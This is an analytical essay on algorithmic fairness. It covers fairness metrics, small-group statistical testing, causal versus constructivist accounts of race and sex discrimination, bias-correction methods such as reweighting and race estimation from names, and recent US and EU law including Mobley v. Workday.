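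Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on the COMPAS data and three other standard datasets, about incomes, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model with more and more features. As the models became more accurate, the total fell about as predicted. They also tried published methods for making models fairer. Those that reduced one kind of gap usually increased another and often made the model less accurate, which increased the total. When the researchers penalised a COMPAS model for score gaps among people with a new arrest, the gap among people without one grew until it reversed direction.

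This is a good argument for collecting better information before adjusting a model's output. But Elzayn and Goldin's term "total unfairness" overstates what the sum measures. As they acknowledge, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a small total can hide two large gaps. Accuracy is also measured against recorded outcomes, so a model could become more accurate by better predicting biased arrests.

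The conflict is weaker when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. In an example adapted from theirs, exam marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a program predicts 25 for everyone below 50 and 75 for everyone above. One group makes up 90% of the people above 50 and 10% of those below, and membership is otherwise unrelated to marks. Among people with the same prediction, both groups have the same average mark, and people with the same mark get the same prediction. The program meets both kinds of condition, although its predictions are imperfect and the groups' average marks are very different.

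### Small and intersecting groups

All these formulas treat the rates as known, but an auditor has to estimate them from a sample. This becomes difficult when the auditor combines attributes, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they found the highest error rates among darker-skinned women. The COMPAS data record six racial groups, three age groups and two sexes, and some of the 36 combinations contain very few people.

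Auditors often use a fixed limit, such as a 10-point gap in selection rates, whatever the size of the group. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the limit with a statistical test, and Ferrara's 2026 thesis includes the method. For large groups they compare the gap with its standard error, which for independent samples is

√[*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*n*₁ + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)/*n*₂],

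where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sizes of the group and of everyone else. A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a program selects 40% of a group and 50% of a much larger remainder. With 20 people in the group, the standard error is about 11 points and the gap means little. With 2,000 people it is about 1 point, and the same gap is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

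The standard error is unreliable for very small groups, so the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation if fewer than 30 people inside or outside the group got either decision. The calculation first treats all possible rates as equally plausible, then uses the observed counts to update how plausible each rate is, and simulates thousands of possible gaps. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the auditor reports a disparity.

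The calculation also shows when an audit cannot succeed. If a program rejects half of all applicants, the test finds a disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least nine are rejected. If the program rejects 90% of all applicants, the test can find a disadvantage only in groups of at least 35, even when every member is rejected. Ferrara and colleagues call group sizes below this minimum the "no-power" zone. In 20 random divisions of the COMPAS data, the fixed limit flagged one small group about half the time, while the new test never did. In census income data, the new test found a significant disparity in a large group that the fixed limit missed.

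The test is better than a fixed limit at separating real disparities from noise. It doesn't show whether a disparity matters, because even a trivial one is statistically significant in a large enough sample. Failing to find a significant disparity in a group of ten is not evidence of fair treatment. An auditor who tests 36 fairly treated groups at the usual 5% level should expect about two false alarms.

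### What the measures take as given

Every group measure depends on group labels, and the choice of labels affects what an audit can find. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's dataset to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. For the SAT study, Cleary had to assemble the labels from admissions records, a list kept by a civil rights organisation and class photographs.

Except for demographic parity and some versions of individual fairness, the measures above also rely on the recorded outcome being accurate. COMPAS was supposed to predict new offences, but the data record only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being arrested. If police catch offenders in one group more often, as in East and West, the groups can have different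 recorded base rates even if they reoffend at the same rate. The impossibility theorem would still apply to the records, although a score based on actual offences might avoid the conflict. Flores and colleagues accept that arrest rates reflect the justice system as well as defendants' behaviour, but they treat the difference as a fact about the world that a score should reproduce. That is reasonable if the aim is to forecast arrests, but much less reasonable if a judge reads the score as a forecast of crime.

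The measures also take the decision itself for granted. A county that jailed every defendant would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. A false positive may even benefit the defendant if a higher score leads to help with housing or drug treatment instead of jail. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a re-offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. By the threshold rule for hiring, a ratio of 2.6 would justify flagging anyone with a risk above 28%. Even defendants with low COMPAS scores had an average risk above that. Few people would accept jailing nearly everyone on this basis, which suggests that the estimated costs leave out much of what detention does to the people detained.

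### What a simple measure can still find

The measures are still useful, because an auditor can find a fault without a complete definition of fairness. The study of the health software did this by comparing illness among patients with equal scores, and *Gender Shades* did it by comparing error rates.

A high COMPAS score indicated a lower risk of re-offending for women than for men, although the dispute about race drew attention away from this fault. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score re-offended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who interpreted the score the same way for both would have overestimated the danger from women. Comparing outcomes at the same score was enough to detect the problem. Northpointe already sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

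## Whether the effect of race or sex can be isolated

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared when researchers compared men and women within each department, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place, such as humanities and social science departments. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses the case because researchers often use it to explain what it means for sex to cause a decision.

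Invented figures for two departments show how both findings can be true:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Roomy department | 360 of 600 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Crowded department | 80 of 400 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Both | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |

Comparing overall rates can't settle whether this is discrimination, so many lawyers and computer scientists define discrimination by its cause. By this definition, a decision is discriminatory if changing only the person's race or sex would have changed the decision. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes an American court that called this "the central question in any employment-discrimination case". The computer scientist Judea Pearl cites the ruling to support his causal theory.

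### Paths from sex to admission

Pearl draws the Berkeley case as a diagram with three boxes, for sex, department choice and admission. One arrow runs from sex to department choice, and another from department choice to admission. There is also an arrow straight from sex to admission. In symbols,

*C* = *f*(*S*) and *Y* = *g*(*S*, *C*),

where *S* is the applicant's sex, *C* the chosen department and *Y* the decision.

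The direct effect of sex is the difference it would make if the committees saw a different sex on the form but each applicant applied to the same department. Pearl treats this effect as intentional discrimination. The direct effect is zero in the invented figures. The indirect effect is the difference it would make if women chose departments as men do but the committees still saw their sex as female. Women's admission rate would then be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, so the indirect effect accounts for the whole 9-point gap.

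Equal admission rates within departments don't prove that sex has no direct effect. Another of Pearl's diagrams of the case includes the applicants' aptitude, which nobody recorded. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal rates would hide discrimination against them.

Under path-specific fairness, an auditor decides which paths from sex to the decision are unfair, and sex must have no effect along those paths. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, allows no effect along any path. A program must give a person the same output as it would have if that person had been of another sex. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) uses the example of a 27-year-old man who earns 65,000 a year and has a 60% chance of getting a loan. Changing only the gender on his record would not be enough to test for counterfactual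 fairness, because his other features might also have been different if he had been a woman.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a program admitted 60% of applicants to the roomy department and 20% to the crowded one without using their sex. It would fail counterfactual fairness, because some of the women would have chosen the roomy department if they had been men. It would pass a path-specific test if the auditor accepted department choice as a fair path.

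### The constructivist objection

In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that charging him for it as a Black man would be discrimination, but denies that such an experiment isolates the effect of race alone. The argument, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend to sex, is roughly this:

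1. To isolate the effect of race, one must be able to change a person's race and leave everything else as it was.
2. Race is a social category. Belonging to one consists partly in the schooling, neighbourhoods and treatment that go with it.
3. A thing cannot cause what it partly consists of.
4. Schooling, neighbourhood and treatment are therefore not separate effects that one can hold fixed while switching race.
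5. So no experiment or model can isolate the effect of race alone.

Pearl's diagrams assume that each arrow stands for a mechanism that someone could change without changing the others, a property called modularity.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to explain the difference between causing something and consisting of it. Belief in the resurrection is part of what being Catholic means, not an effect of it the way a broken window is an effect of a thrown stone. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, a modular diagram would imply that "Catholic" still meant what it means today.

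They apply this to sex by asking what makes discrimination a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind. If society also steered those people away from mathematics and certain careers, rejecting them would be the kind of wrong discrimination law exists to prevent. On this argument, sex must be more than a bodily trait, or there would be no special reason to object to decisions based on it.

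This explains well why sex discrimination is worse than rejecting people on a whim about their earlobes. But an experiment doesn't have to include that explanation to show that an officer rejects women. Researchers can then use history to explain why the rejections matter.

The claim about what racial categories consist of is more open to dispute. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, distinguish "thin" and "thick" versions of constructivism. On the thin version, only appearance and ancestry make someone a member of a race, so schooling can still be an effect of race. The thick version adds social facts such as education, work and housing. Mossé and colleagues argue that this does not imply people could change their race by moving house, because a feature can help to make up a person's race without being enough to change it.

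The thick version still allows some tests. A woman who applies to study mathematics is no less a woman, just as a Catholic who rejects the pope can still be a Catholic. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this about individuals. Their claim is about society, where mathematics is "a male-y thing". Whether Berkeley's committees marked women down is a question about individual decisions, and it could be tested by changing the sex on a few application forms, which would not alter the reputation of mathematics.

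The objection is much stronger against predictions about a changed society. The calculation of the indirect effect assumed that departments would keep admitting 60% and 20% of applicants even if women chose departments as men do. If the number of places stayed the same, the roomy department would have 1,080 applicants for 540 places and the crowded one 720 for 180. Their admission rates would become 50% and 25%, and women's overall rate would be 40%, not 44%. A society in which women and men made the same choices would probably also have different schools, careers and ideas about women.

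Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, applies the constructivist view to algorithms and asks when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. If living in a segregated district is part of what race is, a bank that scores applicants by district may be judging them by race even after it deletes the race column. This view would help programmers who want to remove racial proxies, because they first need to know what counts as one, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition "far from obvious". But a broad enough account of race could make almost every useful feature a racial one, and the bank would still have to decide which it may use.

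### Changing what an employer perceives

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the perception of race instead of race itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race, but can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on the résumé.

Experiments can isolate the effect of race well in job applications. In a 2004 experiment, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more interview calls than those with Black-sounding names. The applicants were fictitious, so no difference in upbringing could explain the gap.

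Varying race to isolate its effect does not work for decisions about where to send police. Kohler-Hausmann points out that commanders always know the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods they are choosing between, so there is no moment when a researcher could vary it. Racial make-up may also affect commanders' other impressions of a neighbourhood. In one study, it was a better predictor of how disorderly people thought a neighbourhood was than the disorder researchers had observed there.

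Even in résumé experiments, researchers can't always tell what the employer perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite experiments in which Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. Suppose employers call back 20% of applicants with white names and 12% of those with Black names when the résumés don't mention criminal records, but 20% and 17% when every résumé states that the applicant has no record. Both experiments changed only the names, yet the gap is 8 points in the first and 3 in the second. An auditor who thinks it wrong to suspect people of crime because of their names should report the 8 points. Reporting only the 3 points as discrimination implies that it is acceptable for employers to act on such suspicions, which is a moral position and not a statistical result.

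Constructivists can still measure discrimination. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, defines discrimination as acting on perceived social identity, and recommends measuring how strongly a signal changes that perception. For example, if a name raises the share of employers who think an applicant is Black from 10% to 60%, and callbacks fall by 4 points, then raising that share from 0% to 100% would lower callbacks by about 8 points (4/0.5). This estimate holds only if the name affects employers through perceived race alone, and not through perceived class, for example.

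### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Some statisticians hold that only something an experimenter could change can be a cause. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that this principle excludes race and gender as treatments, and contrasts it with the view of Pearl and his followers that physical manipulation is not strictly necessary.

Pearl's side has the stronger argument. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing similar people who do and don't. Similarly, nobody could have changed the sex of Berkeley's applicants, but each department's records gave useful evidence about its admissions committee.

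But this does not answer the constructivists. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical limits on experiments are not the problem, but asks what the imagined change would be. Holding history, language and institutions fixed would not reveal the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay, because little would remain to compare.

The same difficulty arises with a proposal in health research to estimate how large the health gap between Black and white Americans would be if both groups had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood circumstances. Kohler-Hausmann asks why race would affect health in the same way in such a different society. The estimate could still describe how health differs today between Black and white people in similar circumstances, but it would be a poor forecast of how equalising those circumstances would change the gap.

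### Models that leave open what sex is

Another reply is that a model can be useful without capturing what race or sex is. Dong and Wang defend labels of perceived gender this way, arguing that they describe gender poorly but can still reveal sexism. The reply works when it is clear what to change. For example, an auditor can change the sex on a loan application, rerun the lender's program, and interpret the result without a theory of sex.

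Comparing people who differ only in race or sex fails to isolate the effect of that trait when people disagree about what "everything else the same" means. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for a job with identical résumés and wear identical skirts, and an employer who rejects only the man. The clothes are the same, but employers expect only women to wear skirts. Whether the rejection counts as sex discrimination depends on whether an employer may enforce that expectation.

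The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority called this sex discrimination because the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men. The dissenters replied that it would have fired a woman who was attracted to women. Both sides imagined changing the employee's sex, but the majority held the sex of his partners fixed, while the dissenters held his sexual orientation fixed. The causal test gives opposite answers in the two comparisons and provides no basis for choosing between them.

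### A causal model with two levels

Mossé and colleagues try to keep the causal definition without rejecting thick constructivism. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it does so because the object is crimson or because the object is red. Red does not cause crimson, so the two don't belong in the same causal diagram. But each can have its own diagram, with a rule connecting them that assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

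Race can work in the same way. The detailed diagram contains names, schools, work histories and other features, and the simpler one contains only race and the employer's decision. Changing a name in the detailed diagram is then a way of changing race in the simpler one, just as replacing crimson with cyan is a way of changing red to blue. Names can be part of what race is without violating modularity, which has to hold only within each diagram.

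The two diagrams fit together perfectly only if every detailed change that counts as the same change of race has the same effect. Changing any shade of red to any shade of blue stops the bird from pecking, but employers may be less consistent. Suppose changing "Greg" to "Jamal" lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 4 points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 12. Race then has no single effect, and its average effect depends on how much weight each change gets.

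The two-level model is a reply to the objection that treating race as a cause is incoherent. Mossé and colleagues say it is largely an empirical question whether race has effects consistent enough to make it a useful cause. They also accept that combining different effects into one measure requires a judgement about what makes discrimination wrong.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) offers a more practical method for people who think a program has discriminated against them. It also accepts that race and sex are social constructs, and concludes that a person's other features should change when race or sex does. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns 40,000, and a causal model estimates that she would have earned 50,000 as a man. The method compares her with men who earn about 50,000, not 40,000. A bank that treated equal incomes equally could therefore fail the test. That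 result makes sense if lenders should help offset unequal pay, but a lender could object that it did not set anyone's wages. The method also needs a model of how sex affects income, the kind of model Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

### Which differences may count

The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say empirical tests of discrimination are possible if researchers defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires. Mossé and colleagues also hold that choosing which groups to compare is partly a moral decision. An auditor on either side has to say which differences between people justify treating them differently.

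At Berkeley, department choice was such a difference if the university's only duty was to judge each department's applicants fairly. If it also had a duty to allocate places fairly, it would have to explain why the departments that women preferred had so few places relative to their applicants. Pearl's diagram is the same whether or not the university had this second duty.

The choice of what to adjust for can also decide a lawsuit. The US Justice Department accused the sheriff's office of Alamance County, North Carolina, of targeting Hispanic drivers, and its expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops to estimate how being Latino affected what happened after a stop. In 2015 the judge found the evidence inadequate, partly because the analysis did not account for the seriousness of each driver's conduct or their behaviour towards the police. But as Kohler-Hausmann points out, officers judge both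 after they have seen the driver, so adjusting for these judgements could hide discrimination, as could adjusting for the "furtive movements" that New York officers recorded. Leaving such judgements out, however, could make real differences in conduct look like discrimination. A causal diagram can show that a driver's rudeness comes after the stop, but it cannot show whether rudeness justifies an arrest.

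## Using racial and gender categories to correct a rule, and what the law allows

Correcting a rule that wrongly disadvantages a group usually requires data on who belongs to the group. Benthall and Haynes argue that this leaves designers with a dilemma, because a program that ignores race learns and repeats the inequalities in its records, while one that uses race to correct its results treats racial categories as facts about people and helps to preserve them.

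Facebook guessed users' "ethnic affinity" from the pages they engaged with, and ProPublica found that advertisers could use these guesses to hide housing advertisements from Black, Asian and Hispanic users. Facebook withdrew the feature, but researchers then showed that advertisers could still discriminate, on purpose or by accident, with the remaining options.

### Finding segregated groups without racial labels

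Benthall and Haynes propose a way out of the dilemma, which is to look for segregation in the data without using racial labels:

1. Record features of each resident that influence how people assign race, such as skin colour, income and national origin.
2. Add up the features of everyone in a neighbourhood, so that each neighbourhood has one list of numbers.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods.
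4. Score each person with those weights and split the population at a threshold.
5. Use the resulting groups in an ordinary fairness correction.

A similar procedure for social networks uses pairs of connected people instead of neighbourhoods. The groups would be based on actual segregation, so a program in Amsterdam would not need American categories. It might find a segregated group that no law protects.

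Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the method, and no working version seems to have appeared since. Its weakness is that the first principal component captures whatever varies most between neighbourhoods, which may have little to do with race. In a university town, the share of residents who rent might have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across neighbourhoods, and the share with dark skin only 10. If the two are unrelated, the first component measures renting, and the correction would protect students rather than a racial group. Benthall and Haynes suggest checking the groups against recorded race, but that requires the labels they hoped to avoid. Dong and Wang consider most problems of algorithmic fairness "largely intractable" without any group data or assumptions.

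### Ways to correct a rule

Developers who do have group labels can intervene before, during or after training. They can also change what the model predicts.

Before training, they can reweight the records. Among the 200 employees from North and South colleges, 50 North graduates and 30 South graduates had favourable reviews, or 40% overall. If reviews had nothing to do with college, each college would have 40 favourable ones. Dividing the expected number by the actual number gives each record's weight:

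| | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, favourable | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| North, not favourable | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| South, favourable | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |
| South, not favourable | 70 | 60 | 0.86 |

A program trained on the weighted records gives both colleges a score of 0.4. Treating them equally is right here, because 50 graduates of each did the job well. But both scores would still be 0.4 if only 30 South graduates had done the job well, and then the weights would hide a real difference.

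During training, developers can penalise gaps between groups. The program then minimises

average loss + *λ* × |*q*₁ − *q*₀|,

where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the average scores of the two groups and *λ* sets how much a gap costs. The program needs group labels to calculate the penalty, but it can score new applicants without them. This can have odd results. Zachary Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use the example of hair length. A hiring model that must pass more women but cannot see anyone's sex may give points for long hair, which helps long-haired men and does nothing for short-haired women.

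After training, developers can set a separate threshold for each group. If 80% of suitable men but only 60% of suitable women score above a threshold of 0.5, developers can lower the women's threshold until 80% of suitable women pass. This is the most direct correction, and it requires data on each applicant's sex. It is also illegal in American hiring, where Title VII has since 1991 forbidden employers to use "different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race or sex.

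Finally, developers can replace the target, as the makers of the health software did when they combined health with cost.

| Correction | Group labels in training | Group labels for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting records | Yes | No |
| Penalising gaps | Yes | Usually not |
| Separate thresholds | To set the thresholds | Yes |
| New target | Only to check the result | No |

A correction can also equalise groups by making the program worse for everyone. Tan and colleagues therefore look for corrections that leave no group with more errors than it had under an ordinary, well-tuned model. This test is a sensible safeguard when the labels are right, but it can rule out a good correction when they are biased. The reweighted program above would fail the test because it predicts the managers' reviews less accurately for both colleges.

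### Estimating race from a name and an address

Many organisations have no group labels to use. American law originally restricted lenders from collecting them, in order to prevent intentional discrimination, and the Internal Revenue Service does not record taxpayers' race. Auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study health care. The method combines census figures on surnames and places:

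P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose a person has a surname whose bearers are 30% Black and 70% white. Their neighbourhood is home to four in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood rate gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.2/1.9, or 63%.

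The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. But recent Nigerian immigrants have different surnames from other Black Americans and may well live in different places. Black and white Americans also share many surnames, so the estimate depends mostly on address. The method therefore tends to miss Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods. Errors also arise when people take a spouse's surname.

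Even accurate probabilities can give the wrong disparity. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers in each of two neighbourhoods, and BISG correctly puts the chance of being Black at 80% in one and 20% in the other. An auditor could count each borrower in the first neighbourhood as 80% Black and 20% white, and calculate weighted averages. Or the auditor could fit a straight line relating the price of a loan to the probability of being Black. The results depend on why some people paid more:

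| Who pays $100 extra | True gap | Weighted averages | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Black borrower | $100 | $36 | $100 |
| Everyone in the first neighbourhood | $60 | $60 | $167 |

Weighted averages miss most of the gap when the lender reacts to race itself, and the straight-line estimate exaggerates it when the lender reacts to the neighbourhood, so an auditor who doesn't know which happened should report both figures. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to estimate that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide, but both ends show that Black taxpayers were audited more often. Part of the disparity again came from the choice of target, because selecting audits to find wrongly claimed tax credits produced a larger disparity than selecting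 them to find all unpaid tax.

Dong and Wang cite a 2013 case in which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates of race to detect disparities in car loans. They warn that a company could use the same method to target individuals with advertising. A 63% probability is useful for estimating totals across thousands of borrowers, but it is a poor basis for a decision about any one of them.

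### When different treatment is right

The corrections above mostly try to make a program treat groups more alike. Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a program should sometimes distinguish between them. The US military draft, for instance, applies only to men, so a chatbot that gives men and women the same answer about whether it applies to them is wrong.

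The researchers wrote about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios and put them to ten language models. Some questions have factual answers, such as the one about the draft. Others require a value judgement. Calling Muslims terrorists, for example, may do more harm than calling girls terrorists, because the first insult repeats a stereotype. The researchers measured how often the models distinguished between groups when they should have, and how often the distinctions they made were correct. Models that did well on ordinary fairness tests did not necessarily do well on these, and common ways of reducing bias could backfire by making models treat everyone the same.

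The factual questions provide strong evidence, because a misstatement of the law is an error even if one disagrees with the law. The other questions measure agreement with the researchers' judgement about which harms are worse. Neither kind can settle whether an employer should take an applicant's race into account, because knowing that a rule distinguishes between men and women is different from deciding to adopt such a rule.

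### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 1978, seven years after *Griggs*, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued guidelines on how employers should justify a test that has a disparate impact. The Supreme Court made disparate-impact cases harder to win in 1989, and Congress partly reversed that decision in 1991.

The federal government has now largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's lawyers followed with the opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). They accept that Title VII covers disparate impact, but would limit it to practices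 that probably conceal intentional discrimination. They set three conditions:

- Courts should presume that requirements such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose.
- The person complaining must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not some outside factor.
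- That person must also prove that another practice would cause less disparity and work just as well, including on cost.

The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a different law. It also binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, so applicants can still sue and judges can still disagree with it. On June 30 the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026).

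### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of the doctrine on hiring software is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, which began in February 2023. Workday did not employ Mobley or decide whom to hire for the jobs he sought, so Judge Rita Lin had to consider whether it could be liable at all. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but that it could be its customers' "agent" if they had delegated to it their usual work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

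Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Lin rejected the claim of intentional discrimination by Workday but allowed the disparate impact claim. The plaintiffs say that the software learns from employers' existing workforces and may repeat their biases, which Workday disputes. They argue that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse, a historically Black college.

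The ruling of June 22, 2026 mainly concerned California law. Workday argued that the law did not protect nonresidents who applied for jobs outside California. Lin disagreed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be liable under this law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

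The plaintiffs have had difficulty getting evidence. Workday tells the public that it tests its products for bias, but in May 2026 another judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not have the test data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results, so attorney-client privilege protected the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

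More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to represent far larger groups in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday asked Lin to stop them from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It says each customer chooses which features to switch on, and recruiters decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not include it. Workday also says that 112 of the employers used a disputed feature and nearly 500 did not, but plaintiffs describe being rejected or getting no reply from both groups alike.

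The comparison between employers could become Workday's best argument, since software that was switched off cannot have rejected anyone. But it relies on the plaintiffs' own accounts. It would be much more informative to compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants before and after each employer switched on a feature, but that requires the missing ages. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

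### State and European law

Several states now have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. But under a Texas law that took effect the same day, disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, after the president's order. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, prevents employers from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software and can fine violators up to $1,500 a day, but the state comptroller found its enforcement ineffective.

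Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Developers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. Sex and age are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so developers do not need this permission to use them.

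The original timetable applied these rules to recruitment software from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest, and also proposed allowing the use of sensitive data to correct other AI systems. Permission to use such data may not help much in practice. Dong and Wang note that France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics, so a developer there would have to ask people about their ethnic origin or guess it.

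### Quotas and remedies

Opponents of disparate impact say that it pushes employers towards quotas, and the arithmetic of the 1978 guidelines supports their claim. The guidelines usually count a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a firm uses a test to choose whom to interview, and it interviews 40 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate is then 75% of the white applicants' rate. The firm could commission a study to prove that its test predicts performance, but the guidelines list as many as 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study. Or it could interview two more Black applicants, which would raise the ratio to 80% and cost almost nothing.

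The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) to argue that employers respond to this pressure. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination. Defenders of disparate impact can cite the same case to show that the law already punishes employers who overreact, because the city lost for lack of strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office replies that the city felt the pressure anyway.

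Defenders also have the better reading of the statute. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court accepted that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate, but ruled against it because Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". That counts against the Office's view that the doctrine exists to uncover hidden intent. The view does have some basis in history, since Duke Power introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. In 1991 Congress said it wanted to restore the meaning that "business necessity" had before the 1989 decision, and it is very unlikely to have meant mere convenience.

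Their main argument is that without disparate impact, nobody has to answer for a disadvantage that nobody now intends. One example is the rule that passed every North graduate and no South graduate. Under the Office's conditions, a court would presume that predicting performance reviews is related to the job. The South graduates would then have to propose a rule that works just as well. But the firm judges how well a rule works by the same biased reviews, so any fairer rule would appear less accurate. The conditions are therefore least likely to help when past discrimination has damaged the records.

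The dispute also affects which corrections a firm can use. The Office counts even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, reweighting records by race would be unlawful, and so might choosing a new target because more Black applicants would pass. A firm could still replace its reviews with a better measure of who does the job well, which is also the best correction in the college example. But it has to compare how the groups fare to see that it needs a better measure, and a firm that stopped testing for bias would have little reason to look for 20 wrong reviews. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.
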